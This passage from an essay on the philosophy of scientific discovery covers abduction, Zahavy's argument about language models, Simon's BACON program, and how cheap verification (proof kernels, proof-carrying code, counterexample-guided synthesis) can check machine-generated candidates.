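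Larry Laudan and Kenneth Schaffner made the more damaging objection that the second line of the schema already mentions the hypothesis, or at least its kind, so somebody must have thought of it before then. The schema is therefore a way of assessing an existing idea. Hanson could hardly deny this, since he agreed that nobody could write a manual for making discoveries and left room for "sheer genius".

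Laudan's remedy was to treat this assessment as a separate stage. He kept "discovery" for the moment when an idea first occurs to someone, and put a context of pursuit between discovery and justification, in which one asks whether the idea deserves further work. In *Discovery and Justification*, first published in 1978, Carl Kordig similarly separates initial thinking, plausibility and acceptability. On his account, a hypothesis needs good reasons to be plausible and to be acceptable, but not to be thought of. Schaffner calls the preliminary assessment "weak" evaluation, in contrast to "strong" evaluation, which gives reasons for thinking a hypothesis at least approximately true.

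The notion of pursuit preserves most of what Hanson wanted, but it doesn't explain how an idea first arises. With this in mind, Lorenzo Magnani distinguishes selective from creative abduction. In selective abduction, one picks an explanation from a stock of known ones, as a doctor does when she diagnoses measles. In creative abduction, one produces a new explanation, as when medical researchers form the idea of a new disease.

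The boundary may not be sharp. Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology, reconstructs how scientists discovered the way cells make proteins. In her account, they started with a familiar, general pattern for chemical reactions, in which two reactants yield a product, then filled it in and modified it to arrive at a new mechanism.

### An overflow that the model rules out

Suppose the tank has an overflow pipe just above the 5-metre mark, and one morning water is running out of it. According to the log, the valve was shut and the level rose from 5 metres to 5.02 within a minute. This cannot happen in the model, because with $u_t = 0$ the equation becomes $h_{t+1} = h_t - d_t$, so the level can only stay the same or fall.

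The rise would follow as a matter of course if water were coming in by a route that the equation leaves out. So "there is an unmodelled inflow" is worth pursuing, and the engineers can write it down as a new term $q_t \ge 0$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.1\,u_t + q_t - d_t.$$

Substituting the logged values gives $q_t = 0.02 + d_t$, so the source must have added at least 2 centimetres in that minute. Rain falling straight into the tank would hardly add that much, but runoff from a large roof could, as could a neighbour's hose or a valve that leaks when shut. A faulty gauge would explain the log but not the water in the overflow pipe.

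The engineers now have to decide what to check first, and it need not be the most probable explanation. Walking round the tank to look for a hose takes two minutes, and closing the water main for a quarter of an hour would show whether the valve is leaking. The ease of these checks is a good reason to start with the hose or the valve, even though it doesn't make either explanation more likely.

All of these are selective abductions, because any engineer knows about hoses, roofs and leaky valves. If none of them is the cause, the level could still be rising with no water coming in, because the walls of the tank are buckling inwards. To think of that, someone has to notice that the equation uses the water level to measure the amount of water, which works only while the tank keeps its shape. Adding another inflow term would not fix the model, and nothing in Hanson's three lines would prompt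 the engineers to question the tank's shape.

The new term also changes what the verifier can prove. If the drain is blocked and the inflow adds 2 centimetres every minute, the water rises by a metre in 50 minutes whatever the controller does, so no controller can meet the specification and the engineers need a lid or a second drain. The verifier can prove that no controller will work once it has the new equation, but it would have kept certifying controllers against the old one.

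### Zahavy's argument about language models

Hanson was sure that IBM would "never invent a mechanical Nobel Prize winner". Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a more specific argument to a similar effect. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, asks whether a large language model with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could have invented general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The "jump" comes from a letter in which Einstein drew a leap from sense experience to axioms, with deductions following from there. The argument has five steps:

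1. General relativity did not answer a large error in the data, so a system that only looks for patterns in data would not have found it.
2. Nobody can deduce the axioms of a theory, because deductions start from them.
3. Einstein must therefore have used a third kind of inference, abduction.
4. He did so by imagining physical sensations.
5. Language models have no such contact with the physical world, so they are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

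Zahavy is right that the error was small. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was the drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had blamed on Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no error to learn from.

But the data did contain a coincidence that needed explaining. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, on which gravity pulls. This is why all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Newton's theory accommodates the equality without explaining it, and Einstein, in a passage that Zahavy quotes, called the resulting law of falling bodies "uncommonly peculiar". The law fits Hanson's schema well, since it would follow as a matter of course if gravity and acceleration were equivalent. Zahavy also grants that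 an AI could spot the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. A system that looked for coincidences and contradictions as well as errors would therefore have had a starting point.

The step about axioms holds within any one theory, but an assumption of one theory can be a conclusion elsewhere. Newton's theory of the planets starts from the inverse-square law, which Hanson's example derives from Kepler and Huygens. Someone can also find an axiom without deducing it, by trying candidates and seeing what follows from them.

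Zahavy allows for some of this. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. He adds that it could in principle have tested different subsets of the axioms and so removed the false assumption about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years.

Whether we need a third kind of inference depends on how broadly we define induction. Zahavy takes it to mean generalising from statistical frequency. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models do something richer, which he calls variational induction. They learn which changes in a text affect what comes next, much as an experimenter varies one condition at a time. In his view, they therefore infer general laws and do not merely recombine what they have read. But those laws are about sequences of words, so his account doesn't show that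 a model could form a new concept of gravity.

Zahavy also isn't consistent about what he means by abduction. In Peirce's pattern, one already has the rule and infers the case. Einstein needed a new rule, and Zahavy adds new rules to the definition in a parenthesis. He accepts that the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark, where a solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test for an abductive leap, so he can't mean that language models lack abduction altogether. He denies them something close to Magnani's creative abduction.

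The weakest step is the one from Einstein's imagination to a requirement on every discoverer. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed box that accelerates upwards through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and to him they all seem to fall alike. Zahavy holds that Einstein identified acceleration with gravity because the two would feel the same. But the likeness also shows up on paper. If $x$ is an object's height above the floor, then

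$$\ddot{x} = -a \ \text{ in the box}, \qquad \ddot{x} = -g \ \text{ on earth},$$

and neither equation contains the object's mass. Someone who had never felt their own weight could see that the two match when $a = g$. Einstein's bolder move was to suppose that the match holds for all of physics, including light, and the feeling of a floor pressing on one's feet offers no guidance about light.

One case can show at most that bodily imagination is one way to new axioms, not that it is the only way. Zahavy himself relaxes the requirement. He writes that in mathematics the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems", and he counts Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the sun as the same sort of guide. If convictions and formal structures can also lead to new axioms, a system trained on text might have them too.

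Some of Zahavy's evidence is out of date. He cites studies from 2024 in which language models struggled to work out the rules of basic arithmetic. But he also reports that by 2025 an AI system called Aristotle had produced verified solutions to open research questions, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in 2026. That proof doesn't refute his main claim, because the conjecture and the axioms were given in advance, and Zahavy expected rapid progress in deduction. A direct test would need a model whose training data stop before 1907, when Einstein began work on the problem, since the training data of current models describe the answer. Zahavy reports no such experiment. His argument gives a reason to expect that language models will find it hard to produce new axioms, but it falls well short of showing that they are "structurally incapable" of it.

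### Defining discovery by its result

Zahavy asks what must go on inside a discoverer. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, think discovery should not be defined by these inner processes. They define it as successfully revealing or closing a gap in knowledge. They deny that a discoverer needs competence in the field, insight into that competence, or general knowledge of the subject, all of which other philosophers have required.

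Duede and Friedman's main human example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed "scruff" in the chart recordings from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say whether it fitted astrophysical theory, but she could tell that it differed from the rest of the sky, so she collected more data and took them to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source was a pulsar, a kind of object nobody had observed before. Duede and Friedman conclude that she made the discovery without the competence the other philosophers demand. This seems to understate her competence, since it takes some skill to tell an odd signal from ordinary noise, but she certainly didn't need to understand what she had found.

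Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a program for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule of thumb is to put each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. Researchers had a language model write short programs that score the bins. A separate evaluator threw out programs that overfilled a bin and ranked the rest by how few bins they used, and the best ones went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, the system produced a new rule, which packs items tightly but avoids leaving spaces too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery because it closed a gap that its makers could not have closed alone.

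Their definition depends more on the discoverer than it first appears. They don't count the farmers who dug up the first pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974, because the farmers hit them by accident while digging a well. But Bell Burnell wasn't looking for pulsars either. She differs from the farmers because she followed up the irregularity. A discoverer has to be able to do that, though Zahavy asks for much more.

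Lynch and Coulter, in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*, object to any account that locates discovery in a single moment. They compare "discovering" to "winning" because both words mark a success. On their view, a new idea counts as a discovery only once it has held up and others have accepted it, so even a novel result from a machine-learning program is not a discovery until people ratify it. Duede and Friedman accept that current AI systems usually lack the standing to present findings to a scientific community, but they regard this as a social barrier that may not last.

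The bin-packing case is consistent with Zahavy's view that similar systems are optimisers working within a fixed framework. Here, people had stated the problem and written the evaluator before the language model began. The case still shows that a machine can close a gap in knowledge without inventing new axioms.

Revealing a gap can take even less. A program with no concept of rain could compare the tank's gauge with the model's prediction every minute, and it would flag the overflow as soon as the level rose with the valve shut. To repair the model, someone or something would still have to suggest where the water was coming from.

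## Simon and discovery as search

Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate in economics, thought that suggestions of this kind come from ordinary problem solving. In his view, a scientist looking for a law, much like a chess player looking for a move, searches through possibilities and uses rules of thumb to decide where to look next. Downes, in *Herbert Simon’s Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, counts Simon among the early defenders of a rational account of discovery against Popper. Simon argued for that account partly by writing programs that found laws.

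### Norms for finding patterns

Simon answered Popper in a 1973 paper, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* He thought of a law as a shorter way of writing down some data, or what Mabsout (2015), in *Abduction and economics*, calls a "parsimonious recoding".

In the series A B M C D M E F M G H M, every third letter is M and the other letters run through the alphabet. Noticing the repeated M and cutting the series into threes reveals this rule much faster than writing down rules at random and comparing each with the letters. The faster method will also do better on many other series, so it is a better way of looking for patterns. Simon concluded that there can be norms for discovery. They work like the advice to look for repetitions first if you want to find a pattern in data like these.

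This advice doesn't depend on what the thirteenth letter will be. The rule correctly describes the first twelve even if the next is Q, and anyone can confirm that by reading them. The problem of induction concerns whether a pattern will continue, so Simon thought that norms for discovery need not solve it. If he is right, Popper's argument that nobody can justify a principle of induction doesn't undermine those norms.

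In *Invention and Induction Laudan, Simon and The Logic of Discovery*, McLaughlin argues that Simon's account covertly relies on inductive principles, and that without them it would have no bearing on knowledge. He is right that discovered laws matter because they apply to new cases, since a law of heat that covered only one table of old readings would be of little use. But Simon's narrower claim survives, because even without inductive principles one can compare two methods by how quickly they find a pattern in existing data. His norms help a scientist find good candidates, but not judge how far to trust them.

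Commentators disagree about whether Simon kept discovery and justification apart. McLaughlin attributes to him a "divorce" between the two, while Mabsout reports that he considered them inseparable. The letter series suggests how both could be partly right. Whoever finds the rule has also confirmed that it fits the twelve letters, but would have to check separately whether it fits the next twelve.

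### Problem spaces and heuristics

A problem space is the set of states that a solver could reach, and operators are the moves between them. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, where everyone must cross a river in a small boat, a state is a record of who is on which bank, and the operators are boat trips. The solver also needs a test for success, which here is whether everyone has crossed and nobody has been eaten.

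*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes several ways of searching such a space. In generate-and-test, one process produces candidates and another tests them. This works in principle for any problem, but it rarely succeeds if the generator uses no knowledge of the subject. Heuristic search produces new candidates by modifying old ones, using information from the old ones to choose the modification. Means-ends analysis is a form of heuristic search that compares a candidate with the goal and looks for changes that reduce the difference.

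They call these methods "weak" because they need little knowledge of the subject. Experts have stronger methods specific to their field, so they often recognise what to do and calculate the answer. But nobody is an expert in an unexplored field. Simon and colleagues find it ironic that revolutionary science therefore resembles the way novices solve problems, with much trial and error, while routine science resembles the work of experts.

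Their program BACON, named after Francis Bacon, searches for laws in tables of data. Its states are the terms it has defined so far, and its main operators form new terms by multiplying and dividing those terms. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. It succeeds when it finds a term that has the same value in every row.

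Kepler's third law shows how this works. BACON received the distance $D$ of each of six planets from the sun, with the earth's distance as the unit, and the time $P$ in days that each takes to go round. Three of the planets are enough to follow the search:

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $1000\,D/P$ | $1000\,D^2/P$ | $10^6\,D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88.0 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
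| Earth | 1.000 | 365.3 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON tries $D/P$. This ratio falls as the distance rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ and gets $D^2/P$. That term rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies it by $D/P$ and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant. The search took three terms, while a program that blindly tried every product of powers of $D$ and $P$, with whole exponents from −3 to 3, would have 48 to go through.

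### How BACON reached Black's law

Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out what temperature two liquids reach when mixed. The data were at least 25 years old. Daniel Fahrenheit had made the measurements at the request of Herman Boerhaave, who published them in a standard textbook. People knew that the final temperature was some kind of average of the two starting temperatures, but many thought it was weighted only by the liquids' masses or volumes. Mercury was especially confusing because it is much heavier than water, yet changes the final temperature less than an equal volume of water does.

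Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe how BACON can get from such data to Black's law. They simplify the route slightly, and they note that one version of the program, BACON.4, gave an incomplete derivation, which its successor BACON.5 got right. Call the starting temperatures $t_1$ and $t_2$, the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the final temperature $f$. The program varies one thing at a time:

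1. It starts with equal amounts of water and varies $t_1$. The final temperature follows a straight line with a slope of ½.
2. It guesses that $t_2$ will behave in the same way, because the two containers play the same role. The data confirm the guess, so $f = (t_1 + t_2)/2$.
3. It varies $m_1$ and works out how the mass enters the formula.
4. It guesses that $m_2$ enters in the same way. The data confirm this too, and the average becomes a weighted one: $f = (m_1t_1 + m_2t_2)/(m_1 + m_2)$.
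5. It replaces the water in one container with another liquid, such as mercury. The formula now fails unless the program adds a coefficient, whose value depends on the liquid.
6. It changes the liquid in the other container and adds a coefficient there, using the values it has already found. The formula fits again.

The result is Black's law:

$$c_1m_1t_1 + c_2m_2t_2 = (c_1m_1 + c_2m_2)\,f.$$

The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ are what Black called specific heats. They measure how much heat a given mass of each liquid absorbs for each degree it warms.

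Suppose the program mixes equal masses of water at 20 and 60 degrees. They settle at 40. If it replaces the warmer water with mercury at 60 degrees, the formula from the fourth step still predicts 40, but the mixture settles near 21.3. Setting the coefficient for water to 1 and solving Black's law for that of mercury gives

$$c = \frac{f - t_1}{t_2 - f} = \frac{21.29 - 20}{60 - 21.29} \approx 0.033.$$

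The same calculation for the two lots of water gives 20/20, or 1, as it should. Once the program has the value for mercury, it can predict the final temperatures of other mixtures. For example, one part of water at 10 degrees and two parts of mercury at 80 degrees should settle at about 14.4 degrees.

The data contained temperatures, masses and the names of liquids, but no column for specific heat, so BACON introduced that term itself. When a relation depends on which object or substance is present, the program gives each one its own number, which Simon and colleagues call an intrinsic property, and then treats that number like any other variable. It found electrical resistance and the density of metals in a similar way.

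Black himself probably relied less on the data. His textbook, which appeared after his death, distinguishes the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. Bradshaw and colleagues sketch a version of BACON that would start from this distinction and assume that every body has a capacity for heat, that heat is capacity times temperature, and that mixing conserves both heat and capacity. The form of the law then follows almost at once, and the data are needed only to show that capacity isn't simply mass. They write that the law becomes so "obvious" that it is hard to see why eighteenth-century scientists had such trouble with it. Most of the difficulty must then have been in finding the right assumptions.

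### Chosen variables and tidy data

A common objection is that people had done much of the work before BACON started. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, examines the data and finds good support for this. The first version of the program reached Kepler's third law from three invented planets, at distances of 1, 4 and 9 and with periods of 1, 8 and 27. These fit the law exactly, but they also fit

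$$P = \tfrac{11}{60}D^2 + \tfrac{17}{12}D - \tfrac{3}{5}.$$

Heeffer finds it suspicious that BACON picked Kepler's famous law rather than this formula. The formula's fit is weak evidence, since some formula of this type fits almost any three points. A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would distinguish the two, because Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the other formula gives 69. Later versions of BACON used figures for all six planets that Kepler knew, which makes such a coincidence much less likely.

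Refraction is a more serious case. When light passes from air into water, the sine of the angle at which it arrives is a fixed multiple of the sine of the angle at which it continues. BACON.4 found this law, but its data already consisted of sines, and most of the work of discovering the law is thinking to compare them. BACON.5 received the sides of triangles instead, but as Heeffer points out, their ratio is the sine.

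If the program had searched the historical data, it would have found the rule that somebody had used to smooth the numbers. In the second century Ptolemy published a table of refraction that astronomers used for well over a thousand years. For light arriving in water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, it gives 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree to the end of the table. If $n$ is the arriving angle divided by ten, every entry equals $n(33 - n)/4$. Real refraction doesn't follow this formula. At 80 degrees the table gives 50, while the sine law gives about 47.6. Heeffer attributes the regularity to a Babylonian custom of building tables from steadily changing steps, and Kepler already suspected that someone had adjusted a later version of the table.

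Simon and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They conceded that until a program made a wholly new discovery, people could say that its programmers had supplied the necessary knowledge. They knew of no formal way to settle this, but they had looked for tailor-made assumptions in BACON and thought it reasonably free of them. That may be true of its rules for forming ratios and products, which are very general, but Heeffer's evidence mostly concerns the data.

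In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai reports a blunter complaint by the philosopher Donald Gillies that BACON discovered nothing, because it found only laws that people already knew. This counts against BACON, but other search programs have since found new results, such as the rule for packing bins.

Heeffer does not reject the idea of discovery as search. He shows that Kepler looked for the law of refraction by drawing a diagram of the light's path and trying at least eleven ratios between its lines. Kepler ruled out some by geometry and others by observation, but missed the right one, although it was in his diagram. He was generating and testing candidates in a problem space, but he took them from geometry rather than from trends in a table. Heeffer's history therefore counts against BACON as an account of what Kepler did, but in favour of Simon's more general claim.

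### New terms and the given vocabulary

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a different doubt in *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985). He argued that a program can only form hypotheses in the vocabulary its programmers gave it, whereas important theories introduce new concepts. The concept of an electron, for example, can't be produced by rearranging words for visible things.

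Alai thinks specific heat is a poor counterexample, because BACON calculates the new property directly from its effects and has no theory of what that property is. He compares this to saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because specific heats predict something new, whereas a dormitive virtue predicts only the sleep it was meant to explain. Suppose the program has mixed water with mercury and water with oil, and found coefficients of 0.033 for mercury and 0.47 for oil. It can then predict that equal masses of oil at 20 degrees and mercury at 60 will settle near 22.6, although it has never mixed them. Ten liquids make 45 different pairs, and ten coefficients are enough to predict the result for every pair. This works only if each liquid's coefficient stays the same whatever it is mixed with, and the experiment could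 have shown that it doesn't.

Still, BACON can only attach a new property to something that already has a label. Suppose it receives a year's readings from the water tank, taken with the drain shut and labelled by month. It could find that the level rises by 10 centimetres a minute for a fully open valve, plus a small amount that varies by month. It would then give each month a number that stands for rain. If nobody had recorded the month or anything else connected with the weather, it would have nothing to attach the number to.

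BACON's work in chemistry shows another limit. From the weights and volumes of gases, BACON.4 worked out that oxygen weighs 16 times as much as hydrogen and that water contains two units of hydrogen to one of oxygen. Simon and colleagues deny that this amounted to discovering the atomic theory. They suggest that a program with such a theory would need some way to represent atoms and rearrange them into molecules. BACON.4 had no way to represent atoms, which is close to the limit Hempel had in mind.

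Douglas Lenat's program AM went further in mathematics. It started with about 115 concepts from set theory and built new ones by combining, narrowing, broadening or reversing them. After about an hour of computing, it had reached numbers, multiplication and division. It then examined numbers by how many factors they have, which led it to the primes. These concepts were all new to AM, but people could define each of them using the concepts it started with. So a program can build a great deal from a small, fixed vocabulary. Hempel's objection holds for concepts that no combination of the starting terms can express, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones those are.

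### Stating the problem

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson object that real scientific problems seldom come with a problem space, so scientists have to work out what the possibilities are while they are already looking for the answer. Simon and colleagues had admitted as much about revolutionary science, asking how anyone before Lavoisier would have defined "the problem of combustion". By contrast, the astronomers who looked for Neptune knew what they wanted to find.

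The cognitive scientists Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman drew a similar contrast in 2024. They called solving a problem that someone has already specified the "easy problem" of science, and coming up with the problem the "hard problem". The easy problem can still be extremely difficult, as protein folding was. They thought the hard problem was beyond the discovery programs of the time, because it requires people to keep revising their concepts without clear rules.

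Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, replies that finding a problem is also a kind of search, and that people often find one while working on another. His example is his first research project. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its playground budget between maintenance and staff. His economics textbooks implied that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same benefit. He saw no sign that anyone reasoned this way, and he couldn't see how they could, since nobody knew how to compare a tidier playground with a better-supervised one. So he began to ask how people decide when they can't work out the best option, and he worked on that question for the next 52 years.

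Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had written a program, KEKADA, that works in a similar way. It forms expectations about experiments, flags results that contradict them, and looks for an explanation. It simulated how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered how the body makes urea. Simon admits to "waving my hands" in comparing KEKADA with his own case, because he and Kulkarni had not worked out which further rules the program would need.

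This is a good reply for problems that begin with a failed expectation, but it is less convincing for problems that require a new way of describing the subject. The engineers with the buckling tank, for example, were searching a space in which the tank keeps its shape. Simon would say they should also search a space of representations. But someone has to supply the operators for that space too, and a larger space takes longer to search.

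Human scientists face the same difficulty. Simon points out that any explanation of a discovery has to take as given what the discoverer already knew, and without his knowledge of economics he would have seen nothing odd in Milwaukee. The objection still shows that a program's success in a space people defined is poor evidence that the program could have defined that space. But since people also rely on prior knowledge, it doesn't show that they have an ability no search could match.

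### Checking inside the search

BACON tests each new term immediately. When $D/P$ turns out not to be constant, the program uses how the ratio varies to choose the next term, $D^2/P$. Without the test, it would have no basis for choosing that term over any other. Generating and checking therefore alternate throughout the search, as they do when a formal checker tests a program generator's drafts.

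The checks needn't concern truth. AM couldn't prove anything. It scored each concept on how interesting it was, using criteria such as whether examples were neither too easy nor too hard to find, and worked on the tasks with the highest scores. Laudan would have called this "pursuit", but AM repeated it each time it chose a task.

Kepler's search for his third law also included a check. He first thought of the law on 8 March 1618, but made a mistake in the calculation and rejected it. He came back to it on 15 May and found that it agreed with Tycho Brahe's observations. A historian who put all the testing after the discovery would have to say either that Kepler discovered the law in March and then refuted it, or that he tested it before he discovered it.

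Popper's claim that finding comes first and testing afterwards describes discovery by search poorly. A candidate must exist before someone can test it, but the next candidate may depend on the result. This alternation between finding and testing has no bearing on whether the finished law holds, just as checking a Lean proof every few lines while writing it has no bearing on whether the finished proof is valid.

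The search does affect how much evidence a good fit provides. The quadratic formula for the three invented planets fits them perfectly, but someone chose its three coefficients to make it fit, so the agreement is no evidence for it. By contrast, the new readings taken during BACON's search could have disproved its hypothesis that the second temperature would behave like the first. A check is a real test if the data could have contradicted the candidate, whether the check comes during the search or after it.

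Checks during a search can also stop too soon. BACON.4 stated a law as soon as it found a constant, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it could not recover if it had generalised too far. To guard against this, they had the program list with each law every condition that all the observations shared. Suppose all the readings from the tank came from a dry summer. If the log recorded the season, the program would limit the law to summer. Otherwise it would state the law without that restriction, and someone would have to take new readings in the autumn to find the mistake.

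## When checking is easier than finding

A search program can work through thousands of bad candidates only if rejecting each one takes little work. BACON could test a new term by filling in one column of a table. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on similarly easy tests at a much larger scale, so it matters exactly when testing a candidate takes less work than finding one.

### A cheap test and a long search

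Computer scientists describe the asymmetry with a problem $x$, a candidate $y$ and a test $T(x, y)$ that returns true when $y$ solves $x$. Checking counts as easy if $y$ is reasonably short and the running time of $T$ grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. The definition does not limit how long it takes to find $y$. A candidate that passes is its own certificate, because anyone can rerun the test without knowing where the candidate came from.

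Suppose a water company has 30 valves, each open or shut, and 120 rules of the form "valve 4 is open, or valve 9 is shut, or valve 22 is open". The valves can be set in $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ ways. A computer can check one setting by going through the rules once and looking up at most 360 valve positions. To find a setting that obeys every rule, it may have to try all 1.07 billion, which takes about 18 minutes at a million a second. With 60 valves and 240 rules, a check takes twice as long, but the search could take 36,500 years.

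Good solvers don't try every setting. If the positions of three valves already break a rule, the solver can discard all 134 million settings that share those positions. Most computer scientists believe that no such trick will always make finding a solution about as fast as checking one. Nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

Factoring shows the same asymmetry. Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on has to reach the 23rd, 83, while someone given the answer only has to multiply 83 by 97. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes the same task with two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that.

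A stronger test would also make the search easy. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* analyses process verifiers, which check whether an unfinished answer can still be completed into a good one. With such a verifier, the water company could open the first valve, ask whether a solution is still possible, shut the valve if not, and go on to the next. If a solution exists, 30 questions are enough to find it, but answering them is as hard as solving the original problem.

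### Small proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean contains a lot of software that helps people and AI systems look for proofs, and a small program, the kernel, that checks each step of the finished proof. If the kernel is sound, a mistake in the search software can waste time but can't make a false theorem pass. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem provers, recommends making the trusted part weak, so that it only has to approve small steps. A program that can only confirm that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B" is easier to get right than one that can confirm a whole theorem in one step.

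The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the problem had attracted Alpöge since his student days. He began in an easier setting, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says that Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. According to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

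Lean's official kernel once had a flaw that could have let a false proof through. Its developers repaired it within four hours of finding it, but such flaws are a good reason to use several kernels written by different people. Someone could also hide a changed definition or an extra axiom among 17 million lines. To rule this out, the checkers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. People still have to trust the rules of the logic, the hardware, and the people who read the statement.

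### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from strangers in the 1990s, with a design they called proof-carrying code. Their problem was that an operating system may need to run someone else's program at full speed in a place where a mistake could crash the machine. One example is a filter that decides which network packets to let through. Their solution runs as follows:

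1. The owner of the machine publishes a safety policy, for example that the filter may read only the packet in front of it.
2. The author of the filter sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program a formula that holds only if the program is safe. If the filter reads byte $i$ of a 64-byte packet, the formula requires $0 \le i < 64$ whenever the program reaches that line.
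4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.
5. The filter runs without any further monitoring.

The author does the hard part, finding the proof. Nobody has to trust the author or the network that carried the file. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the owner's computer derives a different formula from it, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still works, the altered program is still safe, even if it no longer does what the author intended.

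The owner has to trust the policy, the software that derives the formula, the proof checker, and the description of what each machine instruction does. Shortening this list is worth some effort. Firsov and Livshits, in *The Ouroboros of ZK*, argue for formally verifying the verifiers of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a claim without revealing the information behind it. They expect people could then safely accept such proofs from untrusted parties.

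### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Proof checkers and proof-carrying code both start from a finished proof. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the checker helps with the search. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced this method in 2006 to fill in the missing parts of programs. A generator proposes a candidate, and a verifier looks for an input on which the candidate fails. If the verifier finds one, the generator adds it to a list and proposes a new candidate that handles every input on the list.

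The controller for the water tank has to choose an opening $u(h)$ such that $h + 0.1\,u(h) \le 5$ at every level $h$ up to 5 metres. The loop might go like this:

1. The generator proposes leaving the valve fully open. The verifier returns the level 4.95, from which the water would rise to 5.05.
2. The generator proposes a valve that is fully open below 4.95 metres and half open from there on. The verifier returns 4.98, from which the water would rise to 5.03.
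3. The opening may now be at most 0.5 at 4.95 metres and at most 0.2 at 4.98. The generator proposes ten times the distance to the limit, or fully open where that comes to more than 1. The verifier finds no failure, because near the limit $h + 0.1 \times 10(5 - h) = 5$.

The generator had to satisfy only two levels to find a controller that works at all of them. Each counterexample is also easy to check, since one addition shows that 4.98 plus 0.05 is more than 5. The loop may go on forever if there are infinitely many inputs and each repair deals with only one of them.

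The engineers don't have to trust the generator, and a false counterexample would do little harm beyond wasting a round. The danger is a false final message that no counterexample exists. A verifier that tried only some levels could miss a counterexample, so it has to prove that there is none, preferably with a certificate that a small checker can confirm. The engineers also have to trust the equation and the 5-metre limit, as they do whenever they verify a controller against a world model.

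### Opaque networks as a source of ideas

In 2023, the philosopher Eamon Duede used the distinction between discovery and justification to defend scientists who work with neural networks they can't interpret. Many philosophers had objected that nobody can justify a claim by pointing to a network whose reasoning is hidden. Duede agrees when the network's output is itself the claim. But scientists can also use the output to decide where to look, then justify what they find by other means. The network then belongs to the context of discovery, and its opacity doesn't affect whether the result is justified.

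His first case comes from the mathematics of knots. Some properties of a knot come from the geometry of the space around it, while others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know exactly how. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, which it did correctly about 78 per cent of the time. By measuring which inputs affected the prediction most, the team narrowed them to three, which they combined into a new quantity called the natural slope. They then conjectured that twice the signature is close to the slope, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the volume of the space around the knot.

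The conjecture was false. The team constructed unusual knots that violated it, and used them to reach a corrected version, which they proved:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature and $c$ is a constant. The injectivity radius $\mathrm{inj}$ is small when the space contains very short loops, so the formula allows more error there. The team had in effect carried out counterexample-guided synthesis by hand. No network appears in the proof, which would still be valid if the 78 per cent had been a programming error.

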